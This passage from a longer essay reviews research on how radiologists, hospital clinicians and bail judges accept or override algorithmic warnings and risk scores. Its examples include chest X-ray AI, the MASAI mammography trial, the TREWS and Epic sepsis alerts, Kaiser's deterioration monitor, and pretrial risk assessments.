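Screening studies record only the final decision, so they can't separate a radiologist's own judgement from the AI's influence on it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using chest X-rays. They recruited 227 professional radiologists and showed them X-rays in four ways: alone, with the AI's predicted probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some participants judged the same patients with and without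 the AI, at least two weeks apart. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions changed the radiologists' answers but did not improve their accuracy on average. Accuracy rose when the AI was highly confident and fell when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident ones less accurate. Clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists were able to use information that the AI lacked.

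Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes in how people combine evidence. A simplified version of their model shows the first:

log odds of disease = log odds from own reading + w × log of the AI's evidence

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its result is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. The radiologist should give this evidence a weight w of 1, and the researchers call a lower weight automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 10%, and the AI's result is nine times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. The chance should rise to 50%. With a weight of one half, the radiologist treats the result as only three times as likely, and the chance rises only to 25%. A radiologist who acts only above 30% would not act on this correct flag.

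The other mistake is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, although both are based on the same X-ray. If both are reacting to the same shadow, the AI's result might only triple the odds of cancer, and the correct probability would be 25%. A radiologist who counts the full ninefold increase overestimates it at 50%.

In the researchers' model, radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still benefit from seeing its output, but double-counting the evidence can make them worse off. Telling them to trust the AI more would therefore reduce the first error but could worsen the second. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to assign a case either to the AI or to a radiologist without AI help, unless training can correct the mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on AI recommendations, also found automation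 neglect.

Experience may reduce rejection without any special training. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others accepted nearly all. Patient mortality did not change. The fall in rejections may mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they became more willing to defer to it.

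### How jurors judge a radiologist who overruled a correct AI

Radiologists also have to consider how a dismissal would look in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. Participants read that an AI had detected the abnormality, that an AI had missed it too, or that no AI was involved. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that they judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had found it. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, published by a company that sells radiology AI, gives the sample as 1,334 US adults and says that 72.9% sided against the radiologist in that situation.

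Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. That seems fair, since error rates help correct for hindsight bias, but those rates would not excuse a careless reading of a particular scan.

A second experiment varied how the radiologist had used the AI. Its 282 participants judged a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) reports that nearly 75% of participants said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the scan had been read only once, with the AI's flag already visible. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards.

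In PRAIM's safety net, the radiologist reads the images first and sees the warning afterwards, which is the order jurors preferred. But a radiologist who rejects the warning would have to explain that decision if the woman turns out to have cancer. If radiologists expect to be blamed for rejecting a correct warning but not for a needless recall, they have a reason to recall women whose images they consider normal. This could reduce missed cancers, but it would also mean further tests for some of the thousands of healthy women who are now spared them. Neither experiment measured whether fear of a lawsuit changes what radiologists do, and real jurors would hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another.

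### What the MASAI trial adds

The Swedish MASAI trial compared whole screening processes, whose results matter more to patients than whether radiologists accept a particular flag. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the software marked suspicious areas. A high-risk case could therefore get a second reader without anyone first having to reverse a decision.

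*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which address the missing follow-up. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* puts the totals at 82 with AI support and 93 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse. AI-supported screening also detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

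Early results from the trial showed about one extra detected cancer per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and others might never have caused harm. If the cancers that radiologists dismiss are similar, each wrong dismissal does less harm on average than the word "missed" suggests.

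MASAI shows that screening can benefit from AI even if radiologists still reject some correct flags. It does not show how many more cancers radiologists could find by accepting those flags, because the 82 interval cancers include cancers the AI did not flag as well as any it flagged but a radiologist dismissed.

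## Hospital sepsis and deterioration alerts: from warning to treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Studies have linked each hour of delay in treatment to higher mortality. Many hospitals therefore run software that searches patients' electronic records for early signs of sepsis. The nurse who sees an alert usually cannot prescribe antibiotics, so even if everyone believes the alert, the nurse has to pass it to someone who can before treatment starts.

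### From a score to an antibiotic order

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed one of the best-documented sepsis alerts, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from laboratory results, vital signs, notes and medical history. When the risk crosses a threshold, an icon appears beside the patient's name in the clinicians' patient list. The designers avoided pop-ups and pager messages to limit interruptions, so a clinician has to notice the icon.

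A nurse can examine the patient first and escalate the alert if the patient shows confusion or signs of a new or worsening infection. A provider (a doctor or an advanced practice provider such as a nurse practitioner) then opens the alert and sees the measurements behind it. The provider can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) explains that all staff can see the whole page, but only providers can order treatment through it.

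If a provider believes the alert, they can therefore order antibiotics without asking anyone else, but a nurse who believes it has to get a provider to come. If the nurse cannot, the alert is stranded.

In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) followed the alerts at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. They identified the patients with sepsis afterwards, from recorded symptoms, signs of organ damage and orders suggesting that a doctor suspected infection.

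| Stage | All hospital visits | Visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS screened the patient | 469,419 | 9,805 |
| TREWS raised an alert | 31,591 | 8,033 |
| A provider evaluated the alert | 28,243 | About 7,600 |
| A provider confirmed sepsis | 10,644 | 5,388 |

Providers evaluated 73% of all TREWS alerts within three hours and 89% eventually. Reported response rates for comparable systems are typically between 6% and 45%. But providers confirmed fewer alerts than they evaluated, even for patients who had sepsis. In terms of the chain formula, TREWS had a sensitivity of 82% and providers confirmed 67% of its correct alerts, so 55% of sepsis cases ended in a confirmed alert. TREWS missed 1,772 cases, and providers dismissed about 2,200 correct alerts and never evaluated roughly 400 more.

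The providers' judgement improved on the machine's. About a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with half of those whose alert a provider confirmed. In the other half of the confirmed alerts, providers may have relied too much on the machine, or they may have disagreed with the criteria that the researchers applied later, since there is no agreed way to identify sepsis from records. A patient whose alert was dismissed may still have been treated, because a provider could start treatment without recording it in TREWS.

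### Which correct alerts providers dismissed

To study wrong dismissals, the researchers looked at sepsis patients who later received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or moved to another hospital. This criterion makes it more likely that the patients really had a serious infection. Providers evaluated 2,463 alerts for these patients within three hours and dismissed 712 of them, or 29%.

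Doctors were more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill. A missing symptom is evidence against sepsis, but an early warning is most useful before symptoms appear. Doctors can attribute a severely ill patient's abnormal reading to other causes, just as Enbridge's staff could attribute their alarms to the planned shutdown.

Providers also dismissed correct alerts more often in the evening and at night, even after the researchers adjusted for the patients' condition. The researchers suggest that heavier workloads made dismissing an alert seem quicker than evaluating it and completing the paperwork. If so, providers dismissed some of these alerts because they were short of time, rather than because they disbelieved them.

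Providers who worked in the emergency department or had recently used TREWS dismissed fewer correct alerts. This fits interviews that Henry, Kornfield and colleagues held with 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals. None fully understood how the model worked, but that did not seem to put them off. They learned to trust it by watching how it behaved, hearing colleagues endorse it and reading about its testing. They also wanted to check its alerts against the patient in front of them; one emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see."

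At the clinicians' request, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. This gave doctors something to verify but shortened the warning time. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

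### Did prompt confirmation save lives?

Among sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time or a provider dismissed it. This comparison adjusts for differences between the patients.

Adams and colleagues published the main study of deaths in 2022. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in that study, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a review of AI tools for hospital doctors. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, Adams and colleagues found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) among patients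 whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours.

However, providers chose which alerts to confirm, and the reasons for their choices could also have affected who survived. Suppose that 500 patients have straightforward sepsis, of whom 10% will die, and 500 have a complicated illness, of whom 25% will die, and that confirming an alert changes nobody's outcome. If providers confirm 80% of the straightforward cases and 50% of the complicated ones, about 16% of the confirmed group will die, compared with 21% of the rest. Confirmation would appear to save lives only because providers confirmed more of the straightforward cases.

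Adjusting for severity removes this error if the records capture everything that made a case complicated. They may not capture how busy the ward was or the doctor's skill. A doctor with time to evaluate an alert promptly probably also has time to order the right tests and check on the patient again, so part of the benefit could come from better care in general. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because doctors dismissed more alerts on younger patients and on those without obvious symptoms, who might have been expected to do better.

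Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without TREWS. Some doctors who confirmed an alert had probably suspected sepsis already. The result is good evidence that patients do better when a doctor recognises sepsis promptly, but weaker evidence that the alert caused the recognition. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers, Katharine Henry and Suchi Saria, are entitled to income from a licence agreement with Bayesian Health, a company that Saria founded.

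### Why staff had reason to distrust sepsis alerts

Hundreds of hospitals adopted a much weaker tool, a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, whose electronic records are among the most widely used in the United States. A study published in 2021 tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. According to Patient Safety Solutions, which reviews research on medical errors, the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

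Many of the correct alerts may also have flagged patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and started treatment could raise the patient's score. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that, in a later test, the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, 63% of the time on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the model's accuracy before tests or treatment to a coin toss.

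Ignoring a correct alert does no harm if the patient is already on antibiotics, so counting such alerts as wrongly rejected would exaggerate the harm doctors do by ignoring the model. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, but that figure does not measure how many useful warnings they missed.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital system can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It scored each version by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen patient with sepsis as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The old version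 scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92.

The next table gives the new version's results with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The second column is the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis at any time during their stay. The third is the number of high scores staff would have to check to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

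| Health system | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | High scores per case within 12 hours | Median warning before clinicians suspected sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

The second and third columns differ because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Counted by patient, a case of sepsis that develops on the fifth day is one success, even if the scores had been high since the first. At the University of Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis during their stay, but only about 3% of high scores were followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The lower figure is closer to the chance of sepsis a nurse faces when deciding whether to act on an alert.

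If each check took five minutes, staff would spend about two to three hours finding one case at those rates. Treating sepsis early is well worth that time, but only if somebody is free to do the checks. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make any alert more accurate.

The new version's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. They also counted only sepsis patients who eventually received antibiotics and had a culture taken, so the test does not measure how the model performs on patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Even so, the new version is clearly better than the old one, which more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using in August 2025. Staff who learned to ignore the old version may also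 ignore the new one.

### When nobody calls the rapid response team

Sepsis is one of several reasons a patient on an ordinary ward can suddenly get worse. Many hospitals have a rapid response team (also called a medical emergency team), which brings critical-care skills to the bedside. The hospital sets criteria for calling it, such as an abnormal pulse, blood pressure or breathing rate. A nurse can call the team directly, which in principle solves the problem of nurses lacking the authority to act on a warning.

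Staff often don't call the rapid response team when a patient meets the criteria. Researchers call this "afferent limb failure", a term that also covers late calls. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* divides these failures into three stages: staff do not detect the abnormal sign, do not record it, or do not act on it. Automatic monitoring can help with detection and recording, but it does not make staff call the team.

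*Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) examined 285 calls to the team at a Portuguese hospital and found such a failure in 63 of them (22.1%). The study included only calls that staff had made, so it left out patients for whom nobody ever called, and the true share of missed and late calls could be higher.

Rank is one reason for the delay. In the interviews for *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (2025), nurses described contacting the patient's own doctors first, starting with the most junior and working up towards the senior doctor in charge. They called the rapid response team if the doctors did not reply or did not seem to listen. Calling was much harder if a doctor had already told them to do nothing. One nurse wondered, "am I going behind your back here". The nurses were allowed to call the team themselves, but doing so meant openly disagreeing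 with people above them whom they would have to keep working with.

These social consequences change the nurse's decision in the same way that blame changes an operator's. A needless call takes perhaps half an hour of the team's time, but the nurse may also face an annoyed doctor, embarrassment and possibly a reprimand. The nurse may therefore wait until the patient is plainly very ill, even though the hospital set its criteria to bring the team earlier. The study's title also suggests a form of the cry-wolf effect in which nurses fear losing their colleagues' trust through their own false alarms.

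Staff also fail to call the rapid response team for reasons unrelated to rank. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a synthesis of interview studies from several countries, lists staff shortages, poor handovers and concern about the team's workload. Some staff had received no training since their hospital first introduced the team. One clinician described colleagues who did not call because they thought the patient was "not sick enough", although the team is meant to intervene early. Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviewed 31 studies and found that missing records of vital signs also hindered staff. A breathing rate that was never recorded, for example, cannot be checked against the criteria for calling the team.

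Nurses need training if they are unsure whether a patient qualifies and protection if a doctor overrules them, but neither will help if the ward has too few staff to check the patient.

### A nurse outside the ward makes the call

Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare organisation, stopped relying on ward staff to decide when to raise the alarm. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor calculates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It raises an alert when that risk reaches 8%, which produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

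Kaiser does not show the alert to ward staff because it wanted to protect them from alert fatigue. A specially trained remote nurse reviews the patient's record and contacts the ward's rapid response nurse, who does a structured assessment and calls the patient's doctor. The doctor can then start a rescue plan, which may include moving the patient to intensive care, or arrange an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse monitors the case afterwards and checks that staff follow the protocol.

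The doctor still has authority over treatment, as with TREWS. But the protocol specifies whom the remote nurse should contact and requires a reply to the alert. This addresses the problem of rank, because calling the doctor is a routine duty rather than a challenge to somebody's judgement. The rapid response nurses also address the shortage of time, because they are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients of their own.

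Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the programme as Kaiser introduced it at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the same threshold before the hospital had the programme. After adjustment for patient differences and changes over time, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). A smaller share of patients also went to intensive care with the programme (17.7% against 20.9%, unadjusted).

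This comparison avoids the main weakness of the TREWS study because the hospital and date determined whether a patient was in the programme group, regardless of whether a doctor agreed with the alert. The trial was not fully randomised, however, because Kaiser randomised the rollout order for only the first three hospitals and decided the rest on practical grounds. Many comparison patients also came from earlier years, so other improvements in care could explain part of the difference if the adjustment for time was imperfect.

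Kaiser's model caught only 49% of the patients who deteriorated, compared with the 82% sensitivity reported for TREWS. The two systems look for different events, so this does not prove that Kaiser's model was worse. Kaiser's results show that a detector that misses half of the events can be part of a programme that saves lives, as long as people respond reliably to its alerts. The study cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the extra nurses, the training and the protocol. Henry, Adams and colleagues object that dedicated staff are expensive, and that hospitals would struggle to provide them for every condition that software can detect.

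A cheaper option is to send the alert straight to the rapid response team. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports on such a system in two ward areas of a British hospital. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and the team gave more fluids and antibiotics. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%). A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the rise in notifications suggests that staff had not been calling the team for some patients who needed it.

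### What randomised trials add

Randomised trials assign alerts by chance, which deals with the problem of doctors choosing which ones to act on, but such trials are still uncommon. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened to patients or their care after hospitals began using the alerts, and only one of the three was randomised.

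The 2026 review of AI tools for hospital doctors describes two randomised studies in sepsis. The first covered 598 emergency patients and combined a flag in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the other group. In the 28 days after arrival, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Because every patient in the alert group had both the flag and the message, the trial cannot show how much the pharmacist contributed. But notifying a second professional means the alert can still lead to treatment if a busy doctor overlooks the flag.

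The second trial took place in a Thai hospital and included 574 patients with sepsis. The model was very accurate, scoring 0.93 on the ranking measure used for Epic's model. With the alerts, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, up from 60.1%, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff were already treating most patients quickly, so the alerts could remove little delay, though they helped a minority who would otherwise have waited more than an hour. Of these trials, this one comes closest to showing an accurate alert that changed nothing, and the cause was good existing care rather than staff rejecting the warnings.

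*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) compared patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients whom they did not. Clinicians acted on 1,409 of 2,906 alerts, just under half. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients they acted on and 2.07% of the others, or about 15 and 31 patients. These numbers are small and, as in the TREWS comparison, clinicians chose whom to treat, so the difference may partly reflect which patients they chose. Randomisation would have addressed this problem.

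*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) examined the staggered introduction of one such system at smaller Korean hospitals. Among patients with an alert, staff started or stepped up antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner after the introduction, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers did not measure whether staff had acknowledged the alerts, so if the software made little difference, the study cannot show whether clinicians overlooked its warnings, disbelieved them or lacked the means to respond.

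The wider evidence is favourable but mixed in quality. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites an analysis that pooled 22 studies with 19,580 emergency patients and found 19% lower mortality where hospitals used sepsis alerts. The pooled figure is only as reliable as those studies, which covered alerts of varying accuracy in hospitals that responded to them differently. Kshatri argues that emergency departments should judge an alert by whether patients get appropriate treatment sooner without more overtreatment, because an alert can score high on accuracy without changing care.

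## Bail decisions: judges who override risk scores

Soon after an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, the judge first sees a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Unlike a nurse who believes a sepsis alert but has to find a doctor before treatment can start, the judge can act on the machine's recommendation without asking anyone. Overriding it is therefore a rejection, not a stranded alert.

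### From criminal record to recommendation

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), still the most detailed study of these overrides, examines one such system in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's formula gives points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions, pending charges and probation status. It totals the points separately for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, then converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. The formula recommends detention when the new-arrest score is 6, which happened in about 16% of cases, and release in all other cases, often with regular check-ins.

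The report that judges in the city received also included information that the formula did not use, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address and a court officer's concerns about mental illness or threats. Judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

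Courts have treated judges' freedom to override risk scores as a condition for using them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted scores in criminal sentencing because judges kept discretion over how much weight to give them.

### The missing outcomes

A judge who jails somebody needlessly never finds out, because a person in jail has no chance to miss court or commit a crime outside. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag, by contrast, may learn of the mistake when the cancer appears.

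Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants. A judge also releases 800, but replaces 100 of the algorithm's choices with 100 others. "Misconduct" here means missing court or being arrested again.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge's decision | Defendants | Known misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 700 | 84 |
| Detain | Release | 100 | 28 |
| Release | Detain | 100 | Unknown |
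| Detain | Detain | 100 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 112 out of 800, or 14%. The algorithm's rate depends on how many of the 100 people in the third row would have misbehaved. It is 84 out of 800, or 10.5%, if none would have, and 23% if all would have. The judge's overrides reduced misconduct only if more than 28 of the 100 would have misbehaved, and court records can't be used to tell whether that is so. When Angelova and colleagues applied the most and least favourable assumptions to their real data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

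They narrowed this range by using the court's rota. Judges covered different shifts, so whether a defendant came before a strict or a lenient judge was nearly random. The judges saw similar groups of defendants but released different shares. If one judge had released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, that judge's misconduct rate would have been the algorithm's rate. If no judge did, researchers can estimate the algorithm's rate from the trend across judges.

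In the example, the judge released 87.5% of the 800 people whom the algorithm would have released, and 12% of those released, or 84 people, misbehaved. If stricter judges release 75% of such people and see a misconduct rate of 11%, extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 13%, or 104 of the 800. So 20 of the 100 people in the third row would have misbehaved. The judge jailed those 100 people and released 100 others, of whom 28 misbehaved, so the overrides led to more misconduct.

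Angelova and colleagues repeated this calculation at many score thresholds to compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. This separates leniency from skill at prediction. A judge who wants to jail fewer people but ranks their risks exactly as the algorithm does performs as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

### Nine judges in ten did worse

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, a figure they kept when they published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

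The result depends on extending the trend line beyond the release rates of most judges, and the real trend might not be straight. But when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about everybody else, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of defendants at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. Still, the judges' choices clearly achieved little. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Releasing everyone would have led to slightly more misconduct in total, about 147 cases per 1,000 defendants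 instead of 132, because more people would have been free.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify that 10% reliably, so the researchers compared two broader groups. They classed judges as "high-skill" if the estimated probability that they did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, a generous definition that includes a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above it.

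High-skill judges did not override the algorithm less often than other judges, and both groups treated the facts in the formula almost identically. Neither years of experience nor political affiliation predicted which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The difference seems to come from facts that judges had and the formula did not. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances, and less to race.

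Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking cases that were irrelevant to other defendants. After a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the misconduct rate among released defendants barely changed, so the judges do not seem to have picked out the riskier people when they became more cautious.

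Better prediction may explain only part of the gap. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or set drug and alcohol conditions, whereas low-skill judges more often demanded money. If supervision or treatment prevented some misconduct, the judge would appear to have chosen safer defendants. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls the evidence that high-skill judges pick out more relevant signals suggestive, since there were only 62 judges.

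### Kentucky: a default that judges overruled

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory to get more low- and moderate-risk defendants released without paying money. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overrode the default of release without money bail about two-thirds of the time.

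In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson found that even the initial effect of risk scores faded. Stevenson and Doleac found a similar decline in felony sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). The scores lengthened some sentences and shortened others, but judges appeared to use them less over time, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

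The selective-labels problem may help explain the fading. Judges who follow a recommendation to release sometimes see it go wrong, but those who follow a recommendation to detain never learn whether it was a mistake. This would encourage algorithm aversion, the loss of trust that follows seeing a machine err, and would particularly discourage judges from accepting advice to release.

Recommendations can also protect a judge from blame. The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive one, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this happened because the recommendation let judges share responsibility for a mistake. Most judges still did not comply, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites evidence that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants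 than for similar white ones.

### Dane County: a randomised trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 in which court commissioners, who decide bail there, received risk scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of first hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues' first analysis of the trial, describes it as the first real-world randomised test of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The commissioners could release a defendant on a signature or demand cash bail, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* confirms that they did not have to follow the tool's recommendation.

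Randomisation offers another way to deal with the missing outcomes, because the two halves should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released on a signature. If commissioners who see the score release fewer of these people on a signature, they must be demanding bail from correspondingly more. Researchers can therefore measure the change in needless bail without knowing which defendants it affected.

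Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this method to 1,891 first-arrest cases. Commissioners' decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when they could not see it and 25% when they could. Seeing it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. Always following the recommendation would have led to worse decisions than the commissioners made, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved well without it.

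*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, commissioners released 45% on a signature when they had the score and 58% when they did not. But outcomes were similar across the whole trial. In the group with scores, 28% of defendants faced a new arrest or charge, compared with 27% in the group without. Missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly either.

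Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score separated high-risk defendants from low-risk ones poorly, and bail seemed to deter few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to post a low cash bail. Because the choice would not change what the rest did, even perfect predictions could have improved few outcomes.

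Two differences help reconcile this trial with the findings from the mid-Atlantic city. First, the city had developed and tested its scores on its own defendants, and they predicted misconduct well, while Dane County's barely did. Second, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm set to release the same share of defendants, while Ben-Michael and colleagues used the algorithm's recommendations as they stood. An algorithm that ranks defendants well can still do badly in the second kind of comparison if it recommends detaining too many of them. In the Dane County cases where commissioners did not see the score, the algorithm would have recommended cash bail for about 37% of defendants, and the commissioners required it of 25%.

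Reforms that include risk scores can succeed. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2014 alongside other changes to its bail policy. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. Because the county made these changes together, the result does not show how much the score contributed.

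### Aims that the score leaves out

A judge may reject a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that Virginia's sentencing tool would have given young people longer sentences if judges had followed it, but judges systematically departed from its recommendations for young defendants. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but a judge may also think young people are less blameworthy. A departure for that reason would not be evidence that the judge misjudged the risk.

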